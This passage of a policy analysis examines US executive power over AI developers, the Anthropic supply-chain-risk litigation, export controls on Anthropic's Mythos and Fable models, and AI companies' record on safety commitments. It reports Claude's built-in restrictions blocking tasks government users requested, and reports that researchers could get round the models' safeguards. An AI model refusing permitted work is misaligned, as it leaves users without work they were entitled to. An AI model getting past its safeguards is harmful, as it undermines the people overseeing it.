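- In New York, the framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" the subject, so the sentence looks too thin. The new office could settle the matter by issuing a regulation on how much detail is enough.
- In the EU, a signatory of the code would have to commission independent evaluations except in limited circumstances. A company that had not signed would still have to convince the Commission that it was adequately assessing and reducing its risks.

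Europe has the best answer to the objection because the AI Act requires developers to reduce risk, whatever their frameworks promise. A developer that followed a weak framework could still break the law. The earlier version of the RAISE Act, which banned unreasonably risky releases, would have had some of the same effect. But the European code lets signatories define how much systemic risk is acceptable, subject to the Commission's judgement, so the strength of the system depends on whether the AI Office has enough expert staff to challenge a developer's reasoning.

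The other reply is that outside audits would expose a weak framework. This is an argument for requiring audits by law, which California and New York considered but did not do. California left SB 1047's audit requirement out of SB 53, and New York removed its own from the RAISE Act. Both laws require a developer only to describe its use of third parties. OpenAI did let outside researchers investigate the Hugging Face attack, but on its own terms. According to Mission Local, the researchers agreed to examine only 18 days, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity much earlier, and agreed not to assess how effective OpenAI's safeguards were.

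Because California does not require audits, it relies heavily on employees to reveal a company's failures. SB 53 specifically protects employees who report a violation or a catastrophic danger, but only if they are responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents. An engineer on another team would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. The RAISE Act has no comparable section.

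Compulsory audits would share the weakness of the Accord's audits if auditors only compared a company's conduct with its own framework. To fault a developer that had promised only "appropriate" testing, an auditor would need a standard the developer had not written, such as a regulation from New York's new office or a duty to reduce risk like the one in the AI Act.

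## How far a president can oversee AI companies without Congress

California, New York and the European Union can impose duties on AI developers because their legislatures passed laws to do so. A US president acting without Congress must find authority elsewhere, usually in a statute that Congress passed for another purpose. Since 2023, Biden and Trump have tried to use laws on defence production, military purchasing and exports. These laws give a president considerable power over individual companies, but much less to set general rules for an industry.

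### The steel mills case of 1952

In April 1952, with steelworkers about to strike during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. No statute authorised the seizure, and Congress had declined to grant a similar power five years earlier. The steel companies sued, and in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against Truman. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority that such an order had to rest on an act of Congress or on the Constitution itself.

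Courts now rely more on a separate opinion by Justice Robert Jackson, who agreed with the result and sorted presidential actions into three categories:

1. Congress has authorised the action, expressly or by implication. The president's power is at its greatest, because it includes everything Congress can delegate.
2. Congress has neither granted nor denied the power. The president can rely only on the office's own constitutional powers, and the outcome depends heavily on the circumstances. Jackson called this a "zone of twilight".
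3. The action conflicts with what Congress wants. The president's power is at its "lowest ebb", and the action survives only if the Constitution gives the matter to the president alone.

If a president ordered every developer to get a federal licence before releasing a frontier model, the order would probably fail. No statute creates such a licence, so the order would fall into the second category at best. The president could cite the office's powers over defence and foreign affairs, but Truman made a similar argument during a war and lost.

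A presidential order that federal agencies buy only models the NSA had tested would be much safer legally, because Congress has given presidents broad authority over how agencies buy things. A developer could still sell an untested model to everyone else, but it might decide that testing was worth the trouble.

### Why guidance cannot bind a company

An agency that wants to impose a duty on companies normally has to follow these steps:

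1. Congress passes a statute that lets the agency make rules on the subject.
2. The agency publishes a proposed rule and explains its legal basis.
3. Anyone may comment, and the agency has to respond to the significant comments.
4. The agency publishes a final rule with its reasons, and the companies it affects can challenge it in court.

A rule has the force of law if it has gone through notice and comment, in which an agency publishes a proposed rule and considers the public's comments before making it final. Guidance can skip this procedure. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 allows this because guidance is only supposed to explain how an agency reads the law or plans to use the powers it already has. An agency cannot punish a company just for ignoring guidance. It has to show that the company broke a statute or a binding rule. If officials treat guidance as compulsory, a court can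 set it aside.

Congress has not given the Treasury or the NSA the power to make rules for AI developers, so the August 2026 framework for reviewing frontier models would not have become binding even if officials had published it and invited comments.

The 1946 act exempts military and foreign affairs functions and matters relating to government contracts from notice and comment, and Congress has separately exempted most export controls. The Trump administration put the most pressure on AI companies in these areas in 2026.

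### Biden's reporting rule

The Biden administration did impose a federal duty on frontier developers without a new law. In his October 2023 order, Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets presidents prioritise military orders and collect information from industry. He told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies that were developing very powerful models or planned to do so. The reports had to cover:

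- the company's training plans and how it protected the training process from attack;
- who owned the model's weights and how the company guarded them;
- the results of red-teaming, and what the company did about them.

The reporting duty covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences. Anyone with a computing cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations per second also had to report its location and power. At full speed, such a cluster would reach the main threshold in 10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 10⁶ seconds, or about 12 days, and at a more realistic 40% of full speed, in about a month. Officials could therefore learn from the cluster reports who was able to train a covered model, whether or not anyone had announced one.

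The White House said in January 2024 that it had used the Defense Production Act to compel reports from AI developers. That September, the Commerce Department proposed a regulation that would have made the reports quarterly, but it never issued a final version.

The rule's legal basis was uncertain. The act lets the government gather information needed to administer it, and Commerce had long used this power to survey industries that supply the military. Defenders of the rule could argue that the government might depend on AI for defence and so should know who makes it and whether it is reliable. Critics replied that those surveys were usually one-off measures of what an industry could produce, while permanent reporting on safety tests amounted to regulating a new technology. They could also cite *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), in which the Supreme Court required clear authorisation from Congress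 before an agency claims a power of great economic and political significance.

Biden claimed that Congress had authorised his actions, which would put them in Jackson's first category, but his critics thought Congress had never authorised anything of the kind. No court settled the question. A single survey would probably have survived a legal challenge, but quarterly reports with no end date were more vulnerable to one.

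The rule was also modest, giving officials information but no power to delay a model, however bad its test results. The act's maximum penalty for wilfully refusing to provide information is a $10,000 fine and a year in prison, so only the prison term would worry a large developer.

When Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the reporting duty lost its legal basis and the proposed regulation went no further. A companion plan to make cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large models had not taken effect either. Outside estimates put xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, among the first models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so the duty ended at about the time models began to cross its threshold. The voluntary testing agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic had signed with the Commerce Department in 2024 remained in place after the order was revoked.

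### What makes a voluntary request hard to refuse

A developer can legally turn down a voluntary request. But the officials who make it may control other things that the developer wants:

- Contracts. The government is a large customer and can choose a different supplier.
- Security designations. If the Defense Department labels a company a supply chain risk, military contractors may have to stop using its products too.
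- Export licences. The Commerce Department can require a licence before foreigners get access to a technology. For a company with customers and staff all over the world, this can amount to a ban.
- Early access. Officials help to choose the trusted partners for new models, which the law firm Ropes & Gray warned could create a tiered system in which favoured companies have a competitive advantage.

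A voluntary framework can put pressure on companies to join even if officials threaten no one. The law firm Ropes & Gray expected that the framework could become a standard of care if enough developers joined, and that staying out could then damage a developer's reputation. Another firm, Davis Wright Tremaine, wondered whether officials would use the review period to impose "soft mandates" or win concessions.

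### Anthropic and the Defense Department

The Defense Department used two of these levers against Anthropic in 2026. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the background. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 the department gave the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn it asked Anthropic to make Claude available to the military "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, offered to help the department move to another supplier if it could not accept them.

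On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act, the statute behind Biden's reporting rule, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since one would treat Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

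At 3:47 p.m. on the 27th, before the deadline, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military.

The department relied on two procurement statutes, which Anthropic had to challenge in different courts. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports the reasoning of the second court, the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit).

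| | California district court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | 27 August 2026, mostly for Anthropic | 25 September 2026, for the department by 2 to 1 |
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Evidence of a risk | No articulable reason to expect sabotage | "Ample support" for the department's view |
| Free speech | The government punished Anthropic for criticising it | The department acted over a contract term, not the company's opinions |
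| Fair procedure | Anthropic had no proper chance to respond beforehand | Anthropic had prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the decision |

The judges disagreed partly about the facts. Lin found that the department's only justification was a four-page memorandum written after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. The department had also backed away from its claim that Anthropic could interfere with Claude after the military installed it. The day after the designation became final, a senior official wrote to Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a new contract.

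The D.C. Circuit majority focused on what Anthropic might do later. Judge Gregory Katsas said the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to block national security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). He noted that built-in restrictions had already stopped Claude from doing tasks government users requested. Lin had found that one such case, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, involved the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem.

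Judge Karen Henderson dissented in Washington over how the 2018 act defines a supply chain risk, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. (The administration calls the Defense Department the "Department of War.")

Lin rejected Anthropic's *Youngstown* argument that neither a statute nor the Constitution let Trump order every agency to stop using its products. She held that a president who exceeds a statute does not automatically violate the Constitution, and that Anthropic had not shown that Trump lacked any constitutional authority of his own. She still ruled against the agencies that carried out his order, because it was retaliation for protected speech and because Anthropic had not had a fair hearing. A company that loses government business for reasons unrelated to its speech might find it harder to win.

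The D.C. Circuit's decision lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude and barring it from defence work. Lin's ruling still matters for the rest of the government and for contractors' other business. She accepted that the department could choose its own suppliers but found that Hegseth had no authority to order a wider boycott. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably agree to do so, because since 2018 it had reversed three major panel rulings that had favoured the executive.

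Anthropic presented undisputed evidence that the measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, a loss large enough to influence companies that were never in court. A temporary order from Lin protected Anthropic for over five months, but a smaller developer might not survive long enough to get one. In its request for a rehearing, Anthropic argued that the decision exposed American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. CCIA, a technology trade association, similarly warned of more uncertainty for contractors in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

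The department used its power to get fewer restrictions on an AI model. An administration that wanted stricter safeguards could use the same power, but procurement law doesn't require officials to use it for safety.

### The export letter of June 2026

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order on voluntary testing, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter about its Mythos and Fable models. A company had told officials that researchers could get round the safeguards and use the models to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Lutnick required a licence before any foreign person anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, could use either model. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans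 at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Commerce often sends private letters of this kind. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, it usually uses them to tell a chip exporter that it needs a licence to deal with particular Chinese customers. A letter covering every foreigner in the world was unprecedented.

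Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and the regulations under it. The act allows temporary controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The regulations let officials require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

Mayer Brown identified two main difficulties. Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. The department had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely did not count as an export, and customers use Anthropic's models remotely. A bill in Congress would give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought the department lacked it, but this is weak evidence because legislators sometimes propose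 laws to confirm an existing power.

Like Biden, Lutnick relied on a broad reading of an older statute to claim a place in Jackson's first category. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued, arguing that he had exceeded his authority under that statute. Such challenges are difficult because the 2018 act exempts export decisions from most of the court review that agency actions ordinarily face. The decision also received little review inside the government. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control bureau, told a House committee that no other agencies had reviewed it and that the law did not require them to, S&P Global (2026) reported.

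On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Anthropic had restored worldwide access to Fable by 1 July. Without any new law, the government had taken one of the most capable models off the market for more than two weeks. It could act quickly, which matters if a model is dangerous, but it did not publish the order, its reasons or a standard that the next developer could follow.

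### The complaint about de facto licensing

The next developer was OpenAI, which released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners on the day of Lutnick's second letter. Sam Altman wrote that he had planned an open launch and changed it "at the request of the US government". The administration approved a broad release on 8 July, according to an Axios report quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

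Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who favours light regulation, told Nolan in August that the administration was concocting a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". He meant that developers would in practice need permission to release a model, even though no law required it.

The administration responds by citing section 3(c) of the June order, which disclaims mandatory licensing. That section describes the order accurately, since OpenAI could have launched GPT-5.6 as planned without breaking any law.

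But Lutnick acted under an export statute, so he could hold back Anthropic's models without contradicting the disclaimer. OpenAI knew this when it received its own request. It may also have agreed because it shared the government's concerns, or because a 12-day delay did it little harm. OpenAI called the limited launch a "short-term step" while it and the government worked out a repeatable process.

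The arrangement is still looser than real licensing. The government does not have to approve each model, most developers have never received a request, and both known delays were short and came before the August framework existed. But an applicant for an ordinary licence can usually read the requirements and appeal against a refusal. *What Should Be Done* (2026), a commentary from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, argued that not even the administration knew what would make it comfortable with a broad release. "De facto licensing" fairly describes what happened to the two companies in June, but it applies less clearly to the framework that followed.

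People who want fewer rules dislike this system because they cannot predict or limit it. Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law & Economics approved of the order's voluntary approach but warned, in the center's *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026), that the review could favour established companies and give future administrations too much leverage. A Republican who trusts Trump with informal power over AI companies has to consider what a Democratic president would do with it.

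Supporters of a statute object that nobody outside the government can check how officials use this power. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, imagined officials secretly accepting the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election, with early access to the newest models, and leaving out the Democratic National Committee. Officials could also hold back one company's model while letting a competitor go ahead, perhaps one in which the president's family had invested.

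Thierer would prefer the government to have less power over releases. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and wants Congress to grant a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and access to the courts. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders, which come with expiry dates and hearings, are similar.

### The December 2025 order on state laws

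Trump has also tried to limit what states can do. An executive order can lead to pre-emption only if an agency uses a power that Congress has already given it. Trump therefore could not cancel California's SB 53 or any other state law with his order of 11 December 2025. He told federal agencies to attack such laws by other means:

- The Justice Department would set up a task force to sue states.
- The Commerce Department would list state AI laws that it considered onerous and withhold some broadband money from states that had them. Other agencies would consider similar conditions on their grants.
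- The Federal Communications Commission would consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that overrode state ones.
- The Federal Trade Commission would explain when its ban on deception overrides state laws that make AI models alter truthful answers.
- White House advisers would draft a proposal for Congress.

Each of these has limits. The task force needs a judge to agree that a state law is unconstitutional or conflicts with existing federal law. One likely argument is that the law burdens commerce between states. But in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a California law on pork even though most of the affected farms were in other states. SB 53 treats Californian and out-of-state developers alike, so this argument is fairly weak against it.

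The Federal Communications Commission would have to show that Congress gave it authority over AI models, which is doubtful. A Federal Trade Commission statement would be guidance, so it could not override a state law by itself. Conditions on grants are legally risky because Congress controls federal spending, and an agency generally cannot add conditions that Congress did not authorise. States must also know the conditions when they accept the money.

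The task force's known results are limited. The Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Pillsbury. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reported that Colorado had repealed that law by July 2026, when a federal proposal still singled it out. The lawsuit may have contributed to the repeal, but Colorado's legislators had already postponed the law in 2025, before Trump signed his order. In August the department also supported xAI's challenge to a Minnesota ban on apps that make fake nude images, and a judge was still considering whether to block the ban, according to *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026).

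Neither of these laws is about the safety of frontier models. Despite the threat to funding, New York Governor Hochul signed the final RAISE Act three months after Trump's order, and California has kept SB 53. The threat may have discouraged legislators elsewhere from proposing similar laws, though this would be hard to measure.

In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress pass legislation to create a single national standard, which the order could not achieve. A bipartisan House draft in June would have barred states for three years from making or enforcing laws that target the development of AI models, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. A president may therefore need a statute even to remove rules for AI companies.

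## Whether AI companies have kept their commitments

A president who cannot impose general duties on AI companies has to rely on them to keep their promises. The companies have mostly kept the easy ones but have done worse on those that take money or delay a release. Four leading developers have weakened or dropped the most demanding promise, which was to stop if they could not make a model safe. The main exceptions come from Anthropic, which held its most capable model back from general release in 2026, though it also dropped its promise to pause that year.

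### The White House commitments of 2023

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on the eight commitments of 2023. Fifteen signed that year, and Apple joined in July 2024. The researchers split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. For the promise to guard model weights, for example, they asked whether a company had cybersecurity practices for its weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff had access. A company got a point for each question if it had published enough evidence by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored every company on every question. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

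The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%, although it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, while the eight that joined in September averaged 45%.

The scores also varied a great deal between promises:

- Watermarking scored highest, at 92%. Companies that made no images or sound passed automatically, but the eight that did make them still averaged 84%.
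- Rewards for outsiders who report flaws scored 34%, and half the companies got nothing.
- Guarding model weights scored lowest, at 17%. Eleven companies got nothing, and only Anthropic showed that it had a programme to detect insider threats.

All 16 companies had described what their models could do, which also helps them market the models, but only OpenAI and Anthropic had shown that they shared non-public information with the government.

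The 53% is the share of promises with public evidence that companies kept them, and the share they actually kept could be higher or lower. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything. A company with excellent security for its model weights would have scored zero if it didn't disclose that security, and it might have had good reasons not to. Some of the eleven zeros belong to companies that rarely train their own models.

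In other ways the scoring was generous. Wang and colleagues gave a point for any reasonable step towards keeping a promise, even if the company also undermined it. Meta got the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The scores also cannot show whether a company would have done the same without its promise. The White House had set up no system to check, so nobody collected the evidence needed to find out.

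### The Seoul commitments of 2024

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks before a summit in Paris in February 2025. The ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, gives the deadline as 10 February in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). Each company was to set thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable. They also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

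Ten of the sixteen companies had published a framework or a draft of one by the deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already had frameworks when the summit opened, and the South Korean company Naver followed that summer. Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft and xAI published theirs in the first ten days of February 2025. xAI's was a draft, and the company took six months to replace it instead of the planned three.

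Four more companies joined the commitments later, and two of them, Magic and Nvidia, have published frameworks, bringing the total to 12 of 20 signatories. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, names six signatories with no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on devices.

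Mistral and Zhipu (now called Z.ai) still had no published framework in June 2026, sixteen months after the deadline. Mistral has signed the European code of practice, so it may have had to give regulators a framework that the public cannot see.

Some companies that met the deadline did not do everything they had promised. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, found that most of the original sixteen companies, including Meta and xAI, had fallen short on at least one part of the commitments.

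The Seoul commitments also let companies change their approach as the science develops if they publish their reasons, according to AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). A company that weakens its framework and explains why has therefore not clearly broken its commitments.

### How reviewers grade the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. The standard is demanding for a young industry, but a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. The scores are for the written frameworks, and companies' actual practice may be better or worse.

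Much of the problem was vague wording. Every company scored below 25% for stating how much risk it would accept in a way an outsider could check. Many used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions, including whether to pause. A company that has promised only to consider a pause can keep its promise without pausing. Seven of the twelve also scored zero on internal audit, so it is unclear who at those companies would notice a breach.

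The most recent broad assessment is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from AI. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026, and gave none of them higher than a C+.

The table shows these grades, the White House scores, and the governance results from Stelling and colleagues' study. Governance here means who makes decisions about risk and who checks them. The three columns measure different things, so the numbers are comparable only within a column.

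| Company | White House commitments, evidence to end of 2024 | Governance in the safety framework, 2025 | AI Safety Index, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 49% | C+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | 35% | C |
| Google or Google DeepMind | 77% | 12% | C |
| Microsoft | 73% | 25% | Not graded |
| Amazon | 67% | 21% | Not graded |
| Meta | 67% | 15% | D+ |
| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | F |
| Mistral | Did not sign | No framework | F |

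Anthropic and OpenAI lead in all three columns, which suggests that the differences between companies are real, although companies score higher on all three assessments if they publish more. Google did well on the White House commitments but poorly on governance. The index's reviewers also criticized governance at Google DeepMind, where they found it unclear who could stop a release without the agreement of top executives. They objected that OpenAI's leaders could overrule its Safety Advisory Group.

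Another panel might have given higher grades. *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, 2026) notes that the institute has long pressed for aggressive action on AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the method penalised open models like its own. The index also grades safety in general, so a company can do badly without having broken a promise. DeepSeek, for example, got an F but had never signed the Seoul commitments.

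### Model reports that came after the model

Outsiders can check fairly easily whether a company published a safety report on time, because the release and report dates are both public. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on 25 March 2025 and published its first report on the model on 16 April, about three weeks later. Google said this was because the March release was experimental. xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 and published its report six weeks later. xAI had not made the 2023 commitments, but under the Seoul commitments it had promised to be open about how it was carrying out its safety plans.

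OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without such a report, arguing that it was not a frontier model. Whether this broke the 2023 promise depends on which version applies. The July 2023 version covers models more powerful than those then on the market, such as GPT-4, so it probably covers GPT-4.1. By September the White House had changed the scope to models more powerful than the company's own "current most advanced model". If "current" refers to the time of release, GPT-4.1 falls outside that scope, because OpenAI already had stronger models.

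Testing can also come too late to be of much use. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers noted that, by OpenAI's own account, outsiders finished testing one of its models only after staff had used it widely inside the company. This was consistent with the White House commitments, which concern testing before public release. No other company disclosed when its outside tests took place relative to internal use, so others may have done the same or worse.

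### Frameworks that companies loosened

By June 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause if a model came too close to a danger threshold, according to the Future of Life Institute. The reviewers called this a "moving goalpost".

In April 2025, OpenAI revised its framework so that it can adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

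xAI changed its wording in August 2025. Stelling and colleagues compared the new version with the February draft and found that "would" had often become "may". In February xAI had committed to letting outside experts test its safeguards, and to notifying law enforcement immediately in certain cases. In August it kept no commitment to outside tests and wrote only that it "may notify" the authorities. The researchers found no clear justification for these changes, or for some that Google DeepMind made to its own framework.

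Anthropic's change has attracted the most argument, partly because its policy was the first of its kind. Until 2026 the company described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophe unless it had safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. On 24 February 2026 it replaced this with version 3.0, which has no such commitment. Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons:

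- It could not always tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but longer laboratory studies gave ambiguous results, and stronger models were available by the time the studies finished.
- The federal government had moved slowly on AI safety and was giving priority to competitiveness.
- Some of the safeguards it would need for more capable models might be impossible for one company to build. A RAND report had found that protecting weights against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

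The company also told Business Insider that it was responding to "heightened competition", Firstpost reported. This resembles the earlier example of two companies that both release early because waiting alone would put either at a disadvantage.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund from the research centre GovAI, reports that Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards but moved protection against theft by state hackers from its own commitments to a list of recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic also promised to publish a list of safety goals, which it described as "no hard commitments", and a report every three to six months on the overall risk from its models.

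Whether Anthropic broke its promise is disputed. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers outside the company thought it had. In Anthropic's defence, the policy's second version, from October 2024, already had a footnote that let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to cross a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund accepted that the promise had always been conditional, but noted that many people had taken it as binding and that Anthropic had not corrected them.

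They were negative about the change at first but became more positive, because they preferred honesty about limits to a promise the company would not keep. They also noted that the old policy gave a company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it could force a pause. A statute that let developers judge their own models would have the same flaw.

The timing of Anthropic's change matters more to whether a promise can replace a law than whether the company was entitled to make it. Anthropic chose to restructure the policy "before we reach these higher levels", and so before the most expensive requirements applied. It had made a smaller change at a similar point in 2025. On 14 May it narrowed a security standard to no longer require stopping sophisticated insiders, and eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that standard.

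By 8 July, Anthropic had reached *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the fifth version in less than five months. It has at least made its changes easy to follow by publishing marked-up comparisons for several of the revisions.

The old policy had also produced some results. Anthropic says it pushed the company to develop better filters to block help with chemical and biological weapons, and the company switched them on in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months of the first version, and legislators in California, New York and Europe later built laws around such policies.

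### Restraint without a legal duty

In April 2026 Anthropic finished a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that was unusually good at hacking. It found thousands of previously unknown flaws across almost every major operating system and browser, and wrote working code to exploit them. Some of these runs cost less than $50. Anthropic gave access only to selected organisations, so that they could repair their software first. In June it released a model of the same class to the public, with extra safeguards.

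No law required Anthropic to hold back Mythos, and its own policy probably did not either, since Williams and Freund found that version 3.0 no longer mentioned cyber operations. A company with the same policy but different executives could have sold Mythos to everyone in April. The episode is therefore good evidence that a developer can hold back a valuable product for safety reasons, but weaker evidence that written promises make developers do so.

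The danger seems to have been real. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June and found that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws, though its practical advantage in finding them was less clear. The cost to Anthropic is harder to estimate. It gave up about two months of general sales, but the restricted release also brought it publicity and closer ties with large potential customers.

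At least five developers have also submitted models to the Commerce Department for testing without being legally required to. In June 2026 OpenAI went further and delayed the general release of GPT-5.6 to allow time for government assessments, according to *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). The delay of about two weeks was a real concession in a fast-moving market. But OpenAI agreed to it just after the Commerce Department had forced Anthropic to switch off two models, so its consent is weak evidence of how it would respond to a request without the threat of similar action.

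Participation in the August 2026 framework is much harder to assess. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that, when officials finished the framework, the White House would not disclose who had seen it or when companies would begin to use it. According to public accounts, developers have no duty to announce that they have submitted a model or to disclose the results. A developer that hasn't submitted a model also hasn't necessarily refused to, because Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that the framework exempts open models. Even full participation would therefore do little to reassure the public.

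### Sorting the record by cost

When a company keeps an easy promise, observers learn little about whether it would keep a burdensome one. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an observer thinks a company is equally likely to be sincere or opportunistic. Sincere companies keep 95% of easy promises, and opportunistic ones keep 90% because they gain little by breaking them. Sincere companies keep 80% of burdensome promises, while opportunistic ones keep only 10%.

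If the company keeps one promise that is easy to keep, the odds that it is sincere rise from 1 to only 0.95 ÷ 0.90 = 1.06, a probability of about 51%. If it keeps ten easy promises, each independent of the others, the odds rise to (0.95 ÷ 0.90)¹⁰, or about 1.7, a probability of 63%. Keeping a single promise that is hard to keep is better evidence than keeping all ten easy ones, because it raises the odds to 0.80 ÷ 0.10 = 8, a probability of 89%.

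The table lists the main cases from least to most expensive. The order is approximate because companies rarely publish what their safety measures cost.

| What the company had to do | Likely cost | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Describe what its models can do | Almost none | All 16 White House signatories did |
| Publish a safety framework | Some staff time | 12 of the 20 Seoul signatories did |
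| Reward outsiders who find flaws | Modest payments | Half the White House signatories showed no evidence of it |
| Have a safety report ready at release | Possibly a delay of days or weeks | Google and xAI each published a major report late |
| Guard model weights closely | Expensive security and slower research | 11 of 16 showed no evidence, though some may have kept it secret |
| Delay a release for government tests | About two weeks of sales | OpenAI agreed, under some pressure |
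| Hold back a dangerous model | About two months of general sales | Anthropic did, without having clearly promised to |
| Refuse to loosen limits on military use | A contract worth up to $200 million, and possibly billions in other revenue | Anthropic kept two limits |
| Pause if safeguards are inadequate | Possibly the company's place at the frontier | Four companies weakened or dropped the promise |

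Cost does not fully explain whether companies keep their commitments. The clearest case of a company keeping to its position at great expense is Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use Claude without limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, but Anthropic had already given up most of its other restrictions on military use. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta also reversed earlier bans on military work between 2024 and 2026, which opened up a new source of revenue.

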